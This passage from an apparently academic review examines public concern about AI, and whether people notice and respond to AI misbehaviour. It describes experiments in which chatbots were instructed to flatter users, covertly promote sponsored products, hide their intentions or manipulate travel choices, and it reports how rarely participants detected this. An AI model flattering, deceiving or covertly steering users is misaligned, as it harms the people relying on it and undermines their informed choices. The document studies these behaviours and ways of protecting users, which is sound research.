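Concern about AI itself divides the parties less than trust does, at least when the question is general. In the Annenberg survey of summer 2026, 41% of Democrats and 36% of Republicans expected AI to be bad for the country, a difference small enough to be chance. Independents were gloomier than either, at 46%, although the survey included only 157 of them. The gap was wider for some particular harms:

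| Expect AI to be bad for | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The environment | 58% | 37% | 21 points |
| Jobs | 66% | 50% | 16 points |
| Accuracy of online news | 57% | 45% | 12 points |
| Children's safety online | 66% | 57% | 9 points |
| Privacy and data security | 74% | 65% | 9 points |

The gap between the parties is widest on the environment, which they disagreed about long before chatbots existed. We would expect this if people bring their existing values to a new technology. Cultural theory, which Rafe and colleagues use, makes the same prediction. It holds that people see dangers through a stable view of how society should work, so their fears about different hazards tend to go together.

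But the party difference can change direction. Rafe and colleagues summarise earlier surveys in which conservatives tended to be more worried about AI than other people. By 2026 Democrats were somewhat more worried on nearly every question above, and in the AP-NORC poll that September they were 22 points more likely than Republicans to think AI was developing too fast. The Annenberg survey did not include misalignment among its harms, so it is hard to tell whether misalignment is becoming a partisan issue, as climate change did.

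### Whether distrust and concern are the same thing

Trust may explain less of perceived risk than it seems to. A person who already fears AI may distrust its developers because they assume anyone who builds it is reckless. Fear and distrust may also both come from a more general attitude, such as a tendency to see danger everywhere.

Rafe and colleagues found some evidence of such a tendency. They sorted 5,255 American adults into four groups by their answers to nine questions about AI's risks. The largest group, the "Concerned Pragmatists", made up 43%, and a group in "Extreme Alarm" made up 29%. Groups that were more worried about AI also considered driving hazards in their own communities more serious. Their knowledge of AI can hardly explain this, since AI does not cause drunk driving or make people speed. But whether people thought AI would drive better than humans depended on how much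 they trusted it, not on how worried they were, so trust and concern overlap but are not the same.

National totals don't show how many people are both distrustful and concerned. In the September Quinnipiac poll, 74% had little or no trust in AI leaders and 73% were concerned that AI could threaten human survival, so the share who felt both could be anywhere from 47% (74 + 73 − 100) to 73%. If the two attitudes were unrelated, it would be about 54%. A December 2025 YouGov survey is more informative because its two figures are further apart. In that survey, 77% of Americans were concerned that AI could pose a threat to humanity, but only 41% expressed distrust of AI, so at least 36% were concerned without expressing distrust.

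However, that survey asked about trust in AI, while Quinnipiac asked about the people who run the companies. Biały and colleagues criticize this loose use of "trust". The word appeared more than 100 times on average in each study they reviewed, though only about a tenth of the studies were specifically about trust, and it could refer to a reliable machine, an honest developer or a competent regulator. Results can differ even when the questions are similar. Two months after YouGov found that 41% expressed distrust, 58% told an Economist poll by YouGov (2026) that they trusted AI not much or not at all. Distrust may have grown, but different answer options could easily explain much of the difference.

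Some pollsters have asked more exact questions. In September, YouGov asked people in Britain how confident they were that companies can control their models and prevent their use for hacking confidential data (*How much confidence, if any, do you have in artificial intelligence*, 2026). In November, it asked Americans how trustworthy the companies' leaders are (*How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders*, 2026). Someone could think a chief executive honest and still doubt that he can control what his company has built. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) asks separately whether companies are open about the risks of their products, sincerely want to limit harm, respond quickly when harm occurs, and have credible leaders.

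The more serious problem is that people can distrust an AI company without worrying about misalignment. They may dislike AI firms because they fear for their jobs, object to a data centre or resent the founders' wealth. According to YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?*, most Britons have a negative opinion of AI firms but think far worse of tobacco and gambling companies, so even strong distrust of an industry need not involve fear of misalignment.

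The difference affects what people ask for. A voter who blames only greedy executives may be satisfied when better ones replace them. Someone with conceptual knowledge of alignment knows that a careful and honest company can also train a system that goes wrong, and that its leaders may sincerely report that all is well. The bank clerk's method fails here because it works only if the company can find the fault when it looks. People can use trust to judge whether to worry about carelessness, but it is a poor guide to a problem that careful people have not solved.

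### An experiment that would separate them

Researchers could separate these explanations by randomly assigning people to four groups. Half would read a short lesson on alignment, such as the story of the coin, and half would read an equally long article on another subject. Within each half, some would read that an AI company had a good safety record and others that it had a bad one. Everyone would then take a test on the lesson and rate their concern about an honest company's AI system learning the wrong goal, deliberate misuse, job losses, and a hazard unrelated to AI, such as speeding.

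| Explanation | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Lack of knowledge | The lesson raises concern about the wrong goal, mainly among those who understood it |
| Trust | A bad record raises concern, most of all among people who did not get the lesson |
| General feeling | Either text changes concern about misuse and jobs too |
| General tendency to worry | Concern about speeding predicts all the other answers, whatever people read |

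More than one of these could be true, and the design would show roughly how much each contributes. Researchers would need about 800 people for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations from the lesson alone. They would need about four times as many for the same chance of detecting that the lesson reduces the effect of a company's record by 0.2 standard deviations.

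## Whether people notice AI misbehaviour, and what helps them notice

The fourth premise is that people who understand AI alignment better, or worry more about misaligned AI, are better at noticing when an AI misbehaves. Yet someone can distrust AI companies and worry about misaligned AI without noticing that their own chatbot is flattering them. Before testing the premise, it helps to know how often anyone notices AI misbehaviour.

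### Flattery in the middle of a task

In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) gave 24 undergraduates two faulty machine-learning programs to repair, with a different chatbot for each. The researchers had instructed one chatbot to support whatever the student believed about the fault. The other had no such instruction and usually corrected mistaken ideas. The students knew only the basics of machine learning, and nobody told them how the chatbots differed.

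Students achieved an average of 49% of the possible improvement in the program's performance with the corrective chatbot, but only 5% with the sycophantic one, too little to distinguish from no improvement. Yet 12 of the 24 students told interviewers that they had noticed no difference between the chatbots. Only seven mentioned anything like sycophancy, and the other five described the difference as something else, such as formatting or depth of explanation. Students' ratings of how helpful, reliable and enjoyable the chatbots were did not differ significantly, but they thought they had improved the program more with the corrective one.

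Several students had noticed that the answers differed but blamed their own prompts. One thought the sycophantic chatbot had offered no alternatives because they had not asked open-ended questions. Another student made the opposite mistake and rated the corrective chatbot unreliable, although it had correctly said that the program had learned its training examples too closely to work well on new data. The student disagreed and ignored the suggested fix.

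Because the study had so few participants, the share of similar students who would notice nothing could plausibly be from about 30% to 70%. No participant compared two identical chatbots, so it is unclear how many students would have reported a difference that did not exist.

### Bias in the training data

Cheng Chen, Eunchae Jang and S. Shyam Sundar tested whether people can spot the cause of a bias before they see its effects. Across the three experiments in *Racial Bias in AI Training Data* (2025), 769 people examined a prototype system for recognising emotions in faces, along with images from its training data.

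Penn State's *Most users cannot identify AI bias, even in training data* describes experiments in which researchers showed participants an AI system's training images and asked whether the system treated every racial group equally. In the first experiment, the happy faces were mostly white and the sad faces mostly Black, so a system trained on them could learn to treat race as a sign of emotion. In the second, some participants saw only white faces, which would give the system no examples of other racial groups. The third added the reverse of each pattern and a balanced set of images, and the researchers recruited equal numbers of Black and white participants.

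Most participants reported no bias. They generally noticed it only when the system performed unfairly, for example by reading white people's expressions well but misreading Black people's. They then relied on the results and ignored the data. This is partly sensible, since results are direct evidence of bias and skewed data is only a warning. But someone who waits for results can't notice the problem until the system has already treated people unfairly, and even then they need to see how it treats more than one group.

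In the third experiment, Black participants were more likely than white participants to identify the bias, though often only when the unhappy faces were Black. A general readiness to suspect AI of bias probably doesn't fully explain this, because their suspicion depended on what the images showed.

The reasoning most participants missed is close to conceptual knowledge of alignment. A system trained on images in which every Black face is sad can learn the wrong rule, as did the agent that always found its coin in the same place. The experiments suggest that few people draw this conclusion unprompted, even when shown the evidence.

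### Steering that feels like advice

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 frequent readers of e-books to choose a book to keep. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the catalogue as sponsored. People who used an ordinary search page with sponsored books near the top chose a sponsored one 22% of the time, close to the 20% expected by chance. People whose chatbot had instructions to promote the sponsored books chose one 61% of the time.

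Only 22% of the people in this chatbot group reported any bias or steering. When researchers also told the chatbot to hide its intentions, 15% did, and 41% still chose a sponsored book. Most people who didn't notice the steering had never suspected anything. People who did notice usually knew what the chatbot had promoted. In the group whose chatbot promoted books openly, about 80% of the products that these people named were sponsored.

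Like the hiring tool whose bias suits the employer, this chatbot was aligned with one party (an imagined seller) but not another (the shopper). The shopper's experience would be much the same if the chatbot had learned to push expensive books without anyone intending it.

*AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) tested several kinds of manipulation in the same conversation. Its 150 participants planned a trip to Paris and researched a work presentation with a chatbot that tried to steer them in 10 of its 28 messages. It flattered them, favoured one brand, claimed to have human memories, introduced topics they had not raised, or encouraged something unwise. Participants could click a flag beside any message that seemed manipulative, but 80% flagged none of the ten. As a group, they flagged only 4% of the flattering messages and followed the suggestions in 77% of them.

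The 77% doesn't necessarily show harm, because the flattering messages combined a compliment with a suggestion, and a tourist can reasonably visit a museum that a flatterer recommends. The hotel choice is better evidence of harm. Half of the participants who received no help chose the hotel the chatbot praised, although it cost more and had lower ratings than the alternative. Flagging was optional and people were busy with the task, so some may have noticed a compliment without flagging it.

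Influence that people don't notice can also be weak. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), researchers recruited 3,160 people to use a chatbot platform. After four weeks of normal use, they randomly gave some participants a chatbot that argued against their views on universal basic income whenever it could without arousing suspicion. Over eight weeks, this changed attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations. A single conversation with an openly persuasive chatbot changed them by 0.36, about ten times as much.

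The book experiment had a much larger effect, perhaps because shoppers had no settled opinion about most of the books and had to choose one immediately. A chatbot that must stay unnoticed also has more chances to recommend a novel to someone who asked for one than to argue about politics. Whether people notice an AI system's influence is therefore a poor measure of how much harm it does.

### Why value failures are hard to see

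Even plain errors are hard to notice. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 82% of participants knew what AI hallucinations were and 68% said they had experienced one, but 14% could not tell whether they had. One wrote, "I haven't noticed them, but I can't rule out being affected". A reader can search court records to check whether a case was invented, but she must judge a business plan herself to know whether an AI's praise for it is deserved.

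Many value failures also feel like good service. A sycophantic chatbot is polite, quick and encouraging, and it seems to understand what the user wants. Some users prefer it. A recommendation that serves a sponsor can look just like one that serves the shopper. Because the system hasn't malfunctioned, users don't see the usual signs of a fault, such as an error message or an absurd answer.

Other failures can be seen only by comparing many cases. Suppose a hiring tool rejects 50% of men and 60% of equally qualified women. A rejected woman learns almost nothing about the bias from her own result, because an unbiased tool would often have rejected her too. To have an 80% chance of showing that the difference is not luck, an investigator would need the results for nearly 400 men and 400 women. An applicant doesn't have this data, however well she understands alignment, but an organised group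 of auditors might be able to collect it.

People who are trying to finish a job also have little attention left for judging the assistant's character. One student in Bo and colleagues' study was so absorbed in the programming task that the two chatbots seemed the same.

### Telling sensitivity from suspicion

If people flag more faulty answers after a warning, they may have become better at recognising faults, or they may just be flagging more of everything. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that 98% of people who saw a label identifying a chatbot as AI later remembered it, but about 30% of those who saw no label also reported seeing one, so the 98% figure may overstate how many people noticed the label.

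Signal detection theory separates sensitivity from the response threshold. It assumes that every answer arouses some amount of suspicion. Flawed answers arouse more than sound ones on average, but the two overlap. A person flags an answer when the suspicion exceeds her threshold. Flagging a flawed answer is a hit, and flagging a sound one is a false alarm. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the standard formulas:

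sensitivity: d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

threshold: c = −½ × [z(hits) + z(false alarms)]

The function z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. A person with a d′ of 0 can't tell flawed answers from sound ones. A positive c means the person is reluctant to flag answers, and a negative c means they flag them readily.

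Suppose that a group of users flags 40% of flawed answers and 10% of sound ones. Since z(40%) is −0.25 and z(10%) is −1.28, d′ is −0.25 + 1.28, or 1.03, and c is 0.77. After a general warning about AI, the group flags 60% of flawed answers but also 23% of sound ones. The table compares this with a warning that raises hits by the same amount and leaves false alarms alone:

| Situation | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
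|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any warning | 40% | 10% | 1.03 | 0.77 |
| After a warning that raises suspicion | 60% | 23% | 0.99 | 0.24 |
| After a warning that raises sensitivity | 60% | 10% | 1.53 | 0.51 |

A study that counted only hits would rate the two warnings as equally successful. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which applies the theory to people who check AI-assisted work, makes this objection to tests that score only the errors people catch. It recommends placing true but surprising statements beside the false ones and scoring both. It also explains how to handle perfect scores. If someone catches all four errors in a short test, z(100%) is infinite, so researchers add half a point to the hits and one to the total, which gives 4.5 out of 5, or 90%.

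More suspicion can still be worthwhile. If 10 of every 100 answers are flawed, the group in the example catches four of them before the general warning and wrongly flags nine sound answers. Afterwards it catches six and wrongly flags about 21. The warning adds two catches and about 12 false alarms, so it is worthwhile only if missing a flaw is at least six times as bad as making a needless check. A nurse checking drug doses may accept that trade-off, but someone choosing a restaurant probably won't.

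### Whether informed or worried people notice more

There is little direct evidence for the fourth premise, and most of it is discouraging. In Bo and colleagues' study, neither familiarity with machine learning nor frequent chatbot use predicted who noticed the sycophancy. With a sample of 24, the study could detect only a strong relationship. But these students knew far more about how models learn than most people do, and 17 of them still missed the sycophancy or explained it wrongly.

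In the study by Poonsiriwong and colleagues, people who were better at telling real headlines from fake ones flagged slightly more of the manipulative messages (a correlation of 0.19), but they followed the chatbot's steering about as often as everyone else. The study counted flags only on manipulative messages, so these people may have been better at detecting manipulation or just more inclined to flag any message.

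Worry might help by making people try harder. *Catch Me if You Search* (2025) partly tests this by measuring participants' "need for cognition", which is how much a person enjoys thinking things through. Those who scored high judged the accuracy of AI answers better than others when the errors were obvious, but not when they were subtle. Effort alone is apparently not enough when a person lacks the knowledge to see what is wrong.

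That knowledge is often about the subject rather than AI. One student in Bo and colleagues' study said it was easy to spot wrong information "if you are well-versed in the field". This supports the guess that running a café would help Daniel with the soup plan more than knowing about sycophancy would help Ruth. The experiments on racial bias suggest that personal experience is relevant too. None of these studies measured conceptual knowledge of alignment, so they can't refute the premise, but they give little reason to believe it.

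### General warnings

A short disclaimer is the cheapest way to help people notice failures. Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Fakes of Varying Shades*, showed 419 Americans 18 answers from a chatbot. A third were genuine, a third contained subtle falsehoods and a third contained obvious ones. Half the participants also saw a notice that the responses "may contain inaccurate information about people, places, or facts". Everyone rated the accuracy of each answer from 1 to 5:

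| Type of answer | Average rating without warning | Average rating with warning |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 3.98 | 4.00 |
| Subtly false | 3.29 | 3.13 |
| Obviously false | 2.56 | 2.30 |

The warning seems to have made people slightly better at telling false answers from genuine ones. The share of subtle falsehoods that people rated inaccurate rose from 25% to 32%, and the share of obvious ones from 48% to 57%. Random ratings would have marked 40% of falsehoods as inaccurate. If the warning had only made people more suspicious, they should also have rated the genuine answers lower, but those ratings did not change significantly. Participants who saw the warning were just as willing to like or share false answers as those who did not.

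The warning probably helped participants more than it would help people in ordinary use. Participants had to rate the accuracy of every answer, whereas someone using a chatbot at work may never consider whether an answer is accurate. The researchers also used falsehoods that they had asked a 2023 model to invent. A warning about inaccurate facts doesn't alert users to flattery, which can consist entirely of accurate statements about their strengths.

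TRR 318's *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI?* describes experiments by the psychologists Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau, in which people classified images with AI advice that became less reliable over time. Explicitly urging them to be sceptical did not improve their performance and tended to make it worse. We would expect this if the urging made people more suspicious but no better at telling good advice from bad, because they would then reject more of both.

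Warnings about persuasion have larger effects. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, had 3,208 Americans discuss politics with chatbots that tried to change their minds. Some first read a short notice saying that a chatbot can have "motives beyond just providing accurate information" and may present one side of an issue. The notice reduced attitude change by about 48%. In one of the two experiments, some participants were also told which way the chatbot would argue, but this gave no detectable extra protection.

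The notice did not significantly reduce people's trust in AI in general, which Orchinik and Rand take as a sign that it protected them specifically against persuasion. That inference is reasonable, but the notice may have made people discount good arguments as much as bad ones. The study can't rule this out, because every chatbot was trying to persuade and none gave a balanced account. Orchinik and Rand call for research on whether the notice also weakens helpful persuasion. Political opinions also have no agreed right answers, so it is hard to say which changes of mind count as mistakes.

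*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* also found that disclosing a chatbot's persuasive intent reduced persuasion, though only 79% of the people who saw the disclosure recalled it correctly afterwards. A label that says only "AI" tells people less, because 98% of participants without one already knew they were talking to a chatbot.

People can also know about the steering and follow it anyway. In one version of their book experiment, Salvi and colleagues warned shoppers that the chatbot would promote some products and put a "Sponsored" label on each one. The score for how well shoppers identified the promoted books rose from 18% to 35%. This is weak evidence of greater sensitivity, since the labels gave away the answer. Even so, the score was surprisingly low. The share who chose a sponsored book fell only from 61% to 56%, a difference that could be due to chance.

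### Warnings during the conversation

A general notice doesn't identify which answers a user should doubt. In *Safety Nudges*, Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues (2026) built a browser extension that uses a second AI model to check each reply from ChatGPT or Claude for problems such as overconfidence, invented facts and flattery. A small marker then appears under the reply, and the user can click it for an explanation.

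Forty-five frequent chatbot users installed the extension for two weeks. During the first week it recorded problems without showing them, and in the second it displayed them. It flagged about 44% of replies in both weeks, mostly for minor concerns. These are some of the results:

| Measure | First week (hidden flags) | Second week (visible flags) |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of how often chatbots are correct (out of 5) | 4.07 | 3.87 |
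| Overall trust in AI chatbots (out of 5) | 3.27 | 3.20 |
| Users who questioned or checked a flagged reply in their next message | 8.7% of cases | 10.8% of cases |

Afterwards, 44 of the 45 users agreed that the tool had made them more aware of potential harms. The fall in perceived correctness was statistically significant, but the small changes in trust and in questioning were not. Users also did not become significantly more concerned about any of the AI risks in the survey. Awareness of particular faults can therefore rise without a significant rise in general concern.

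Some users may have relied on the extension to notice problems for them. They reported seeking alternative viewpoints less often in the second week than in the first, and one felt "more comfortable trusting responses that were not flagged". Relying on the extension is risky if it misses something. Two to three weeks after the study, however, 26 users said they checked answers more than they had before it, at least when the extension was off.

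Elangovan and colleagues' design can't show whether sensitivity rose. It had no control group, and the researchers counted how often people questioned flagged replies but not how often they questioned sound ones. The results therefore can't separate users who had learned to spot flattery from users who had begun to doubt everything. It is also unclear which replies were flawed. When the researchers tested the system on 100 conversations, 75% of the time it agreed with their judgement of whether there was any problem, and an independent person agreed 71% of the time. A d′ score is only as reliable as the labels used to calculate it, and people often disagree about how to label value failures.

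Poonsiriwong and colleagues tested a similar tool with a control group. When a second AI model detected manipulation, an animated dog barked and the tool displayed a request to reconsider the exchange. People who could dismiss the request followed the chatbot's steering 54% of the time, compared with 72% in the control group, and 13% of them chose the worse hotel, compared with 50%. But they flagged hardly any more manipulative messages than the control group, and afterwards they were no more likely to say that there had been manipulation.

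A timely warning can change what people do without making them better at noticing misbehaviour, so it is more useful for protecting users than for educating them. When users had to write a reply before they could continue, 63% followed the steering, which was not significantly different from the rate in the control group or in the group with dismissible warnings.

The study doesn't show whether the dog made people more discerning or just more reluctant to follow advice. On average, it barked at nearly nine of the ten steering messages, but also at about four of the 18 others. Poonsiriwong and colleagues do not report whether users also became less willing to accept the chatbot's honest suggestions. If they did, part of the benefit came from general suspicion of the chatbot. The size of the effect is also uncertain because each group had only 30 people.

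### Lessons in AI literacy

A lesson takes longer than a warning but might teach people what to look for. The most encouraging evidence comes from research on misinformation. In *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, Simchon, Zipori and colleagues reanalysed 33 experiments with about 37,000 participants. Some participants had played games or watched videos that demonstrated manipulative tricks before they judged news items. Their sensitivity rose, meaning they became better at telling reliable news from unreliable news, without becoming more inclined to reject news in general.

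That finding is not settled, because an earlier analysis of two popular games, using similar methods, found that players mostly called more news false, whether or not it was. It also may not apply to chatbots. In a study by Poonsiriwong and colleagues, people who received an explanation of the five kinds of manipulation before the conversation flagged about 10% of the manipulative messages, compared with 4% in the control group. The difference was not statistically significant, and the study did not report how often people flagged honest messages.

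Two newer experiments tested lessons about AI itself. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), 141 people played the part of a language model going through its training, which is closer to a lesson on alignment than most AI courses are. They rated their own AI literacy about 0.6 standard deviations higher than a control group did, and AI persuaded them less. But their higher self-rated literacy did not explain why they were harder to persuade, so the role play may have worked in some other way, for instance by making people warier. As with Orchinik and Rand's notice, we can't tell how it worked from resistance to persuasion alone.

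*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) compared 76 pupils in grades 8 and 9 who attended a two-hour workshop with 40 who did not. The pupils then solved science problems with a chatbot. Those who had attended judged its answers more accurately and asked more follow-up questions. Their more accurate judgement suggests that they were better at telling good answers from bad, because rejecting every answer would not have improved accuracy if enough of the answers were good. However, the researchers assigned whole classes by timetable rather than assigning pupils at random, so the classes may have differed from the start.

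A lesson can also make people more selective about what they ask AI. Ayre, Taba and colleagues, in *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically*, randomly assigned Australian adults without a university education to see a short animation, a set of images or neither. Both the animation and the images made people less willing to ask ChatGPT higher-risk health questions but did not affect their willingness to ask lower-risk ones. However, someone who avoids higher-risk questions may be no better at spotting a bad answer to a lower-risk one.

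Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, come closest to a randomised test of whether an explanation of AI helps people notice its mistakes. They gave 36 Estonian students in their final year of school either a brief introduction to ChatGPT or a longer text that also explained how it predicts text, what its limitations are and how to use it wisely. The students then solved eight maths puzzles with advice from ChatGPT, which was wrong for four of them. Treating each rejection of wrong advice as a hit and each rejection of right advice as a false alarm, one can estimate d′ and c from the group averages:

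| Text | Rejected wrong advice | Rejected right advice | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief introduction | 44% | 19% | 0.73 | 0.51 |
| Longer explanation | 51% | 37% | 0.37 | 0.15 |

The longer text lowered the students' threshold for rejecting advice and may have made them worse at telling right advice from wrong. Only the increase in rejections of right advice was statistically significant, and with 36 students the apparent fall in sensitivity (d′) could easily be chance. Students who read the longer text felt better informed about how ChatGPT works, but the test shows no benefit from it. Students who took longer to decide behaved similarly, accepting less wrong advice but also rejecting more right advice.

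A text that takes about four minutes to read is a weak lesson, though other short texts have done better. Puppart and Aru cite an experiment by Morrill and Noetel in which a five-minute text reduced both kinds of mistake, as we would expect if it had raised sensitivity. The results may differ because the texts taught different things. Knowing that ChatGPT predicts the next word gives a student a reason to doubt all eight answers, but it doesn't help her identify the four wrong ones. An explanation of alignment could similarly make people like Ruth doubt deserved praise as well as flattery, but none of these experiments tested that.

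## How users judge and respond to an AI's failure

Noticing that an AI system has misbehaved is useful only if the person then does something about it. The fifth premise is that people do. But individual users may like what the system did, or they may dislike it and still keep relying on the system.

### Advice that takes the user's side

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied what happens when people ask an AI system about a quarrel. In their most realistic experiment, 800 Americans each discussed a conflict from their own lives, such as leaving someone out, with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers randomly assigned each person a chatbot instructed to treat the user's behaviour either as reasonable and justified or as unreasonable and unjustified.

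In another experiment, 804 people imagined themselves in a conflict that someone had described on the discussion site Reddit, where readers had decided that the writer was in the wrong. They then read one AI reply, which either took the writer's side or agreed with the readers. These are the differences between people who got the sycophantic advice and people who got the critical advice:

| Measure | Imagined conflict | Own conflict |
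|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to make amends | −28% | −10% |
| Rated quality of the advice | +9% | +9% |
| Trust in the system's ability | +6% | +8% |
| Trust in the system's integrity | +6% | +9% |
| Intention to use it again | +13% | +13% |

People thus preferred the advice that made them less willing to apologise. In messages to the other person in the conflict, 75% of participants who had read critical advice apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read sycophantic advice.

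The comparison may exaggerate the effect of flattery, because the alternative was a chatbot that took the opposite side. Someone who has spent eight rounds defending herself may feel less in the right than if she had talked to nobody. Cheng and colleagues did not include a neutral chatbot, partly because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,099 people that did include one. A single conversation with a sycophantic chatbot did not lead people to blame the other person more, or to consider that person's perspective less, than a neutral conversation did.

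It is also unclear how many people the flattery misled about their own conflicts. The researchers chose kinds of conflict in which either side could be right, so some participants may have had nothing to apologise for. The imagined conflicts are better evidence of harm because most readers on Reddit had blamed the writer, though those readers may have been wrong.

Participants also wrote down their impressions of the AI. In an earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report that 7% of the people who received sycophantic advice described the AI as objective or unbiased, compared with 8% of those who received critical advice. The difference could easily be chance, so there is no sign here that people saw the sycophantic system as less impartial. In the live chats, neither chatbot was objective, because both were instructed to take a side. The percentages count only people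 who brought up objectivity themselves, so they don't measure how many thought the AI was objective.

Neither version of the paper tests whether understanding alignment helps. Cheng and colleagues measured "AI knowledge" by counting how many AI models a person had heard of, but someone can recognise a dozen names without knowing why training might reward agreement. Adjusting for this count made almost no difference to the results. In a third experiment, the researchers told some of the 801 participants that the advice came from a person and others that it came from an AI system. People trusted the advice less if they thought it came from AI, but it influenced them just as much.

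### How much agreement people want

If users punished flattery by going elsewhere, developers would have a reason to remove it. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave one AI model four sets of instructions, or personas. The objective persona put accuracy before agreement. The soft sycophant raised doubts gently, and the hard sycophant agreed with users even when they were wrong. The baseline had no special instructions. In automated tests, the four knew about equally much, but they differed greatly in how well they stuck to the truth when a user kept pushing a wrong answer:

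| Persona | Correct on general knowledge, without pressure | Correct after repeated pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | 53% | 82% |
| Baseline | 54% | 60% |
| Soft sycophant | 54% | 45% |
| Hard sycophant | 54% | 9% |

(The two columns come from different sets of questions, so only the differences within a column mean anything.)

Two hundred people then used one of the personas to discuss three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard. On average, they gave the objective persona 3.66 out of 5 for respect and the hard sycophant 4.47. They were less satisfied with the objective persona than with any of the others, and trusted it less than the baseline. In a second study, 198 people used a persona to get feedback on two emails they had written. The final emails were about equally good whichever persona people had used.

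This does not show that people prefer wrong answers, because the participants never saw the accuracy tests and the policy questions had no correct answers. The objective persona may also have sounded colder, because the instructions changed its tone as well as how often it agreed. Naveed and Fain asked participants about their experience with chatbots, not about alignment, so the study does not show whether better-informed users would have valued the objective persona more.

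People also choose flattery when they can compare it with something else. Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people try a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot without saying which was which. When asked which one they most wanted to continue with, 54.6% picked the sycophantic one, compared with 33% expected by chance. People who picked it tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than other participants to say that it gave the most useful advice. In another of their studies, people had 12 conversations with one chatbot over three weeks. Those with the sycophantic one did not tire of it and felt more understood by it over time.

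The most important evidence on the other side comes from *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026). Conlon and Schwardmann gave 1,500 people decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to share with a stranger. Each person first said which way they were leaning. Some then decided alone, some consulted an ordinary chatbot, and some consulted one instructed to be more sycophantic. The ordinary chatbot offered 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Even so, people with opposite leanings ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together if they consulted it than if they decided alone. The more sycophantic chatbot brought people together less, but did not drive them apart.

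Users also found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable, and there was weaker evidence that they were less willing to use it again. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people expect some flattery, discount it, and still learn from the facts and counterarguments the chatbot does give. In support of this, people who used AI at least weekly moved further from their initial leanings than less frequent users did. So experience may help people handle sycophancy, though frequent users probably differ in other ways. Knowing about sycophancy did not help experts predict the result, as 82% of 249 researchers wrongly expected the ordinary chatbot to push people apart.

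These findings conflict less than they seem to. Users in Naveed and Fain's study disliked a chatbot that agreed less than usual but did not rate the two sycophantic chatbots above the baseline, while users in Conlon and Schwardmann's study disliked a chatbot that agreed more than usual. People may prefer about the amount of agreement they now get, which would give developers little reason to increase or reduce it. Users may also find advice on a quarrel harder to discount than advice on an investment, because advice on a quarrel concerns whether they are decent people.

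### When users know about the flattery

Ruth, who showed a chatbot her plan for a soup business, knew that chatbots flatter people. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, put people in a similar position. They had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict with a sycophantic chatbot. Some saw no label, and others saw a banner throughout the conversation. One banner said only that the chatbot was AI, which made no detectable difference to anything. Another added that it "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". Compared with having no label, this second banner had the following effects:

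| Measure | Effect in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Trust in the chatbot's integrity | −0.18 |
| Intention to use it again | −0.15 |
| Trust in the chatbot's ability | −0.11 |
| Perceived objectivity | −0.11 |
| Belief that they were in the right | −0.08 (could be chance) |
| Willingness to make amends | +0.06 (could be chance) |

People thought less of the chatbot but were about as sure as before that they were in the right. A third banner, which added that such behaviour harms relationships and well-being, did no better.

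The label may still have a small benefit. The figures from Cheng and colleagues' experiment on people's own conflicts imply that sycophantic advice raised people's belief that they were right by about 0.6 standard deviations, compared with critical advice. A label that lowered this belief by 0.08 standard deviations would undo about an eighth of that increase. The label's true effect could plausibly be as large as 0.19, which would undo nearly a third.

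This is the most direct test of the fifth premise, and the result counts against it. The banner described the failure and made people trust the chatbot less, yet its advice still influenced them. But the banner did not explain why training produces flattery, so the effect of conceptual knowledge of alignment remains untested.

By contrast, the warning about political persuasion that Orchinik and Rand tested made chatbots less persuasive without significantly reducing trust in AI. The role play in *Train Yourself as an LLM* also made people harder to persuade while leaving trust unchanged. A fall in trust, or the lack of one, is therefore poor evidence of whether people will resist an AI system's influence.

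Ibrahim and colleagues offer several explanations for why their labels failed. The labels left people feeling just as understood and cared for as before, and that feeling may make flattery effective. People may also accept that flattery works on others but doubt that it works on them. Another possible reason is that a user who heeds a warning about flattery has to give up a pleasant belief, such as that she treated her sister well, whereas a user arguing with a political chatbot can heed a warning by keeping the opinion she already had.

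### Visible mistakes

A wrong forecast is much easier to recognise than undeserved praise, and it can provoke a very strong reaction. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) studied people choosing between a statistical forecast and a human one. After seeing both make the same mistake, people lost confidence in the algorithm faster than in the human. They often avoided the algorithm even when they had seen it outperform the human.

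People respond badly to an AI's failure when they give up the more accurate forecast because of it. A low response threshold has a similar effect. Anyone who hopes the public will react to AI failures should therefore also ask whether the reaction leaves people better off.

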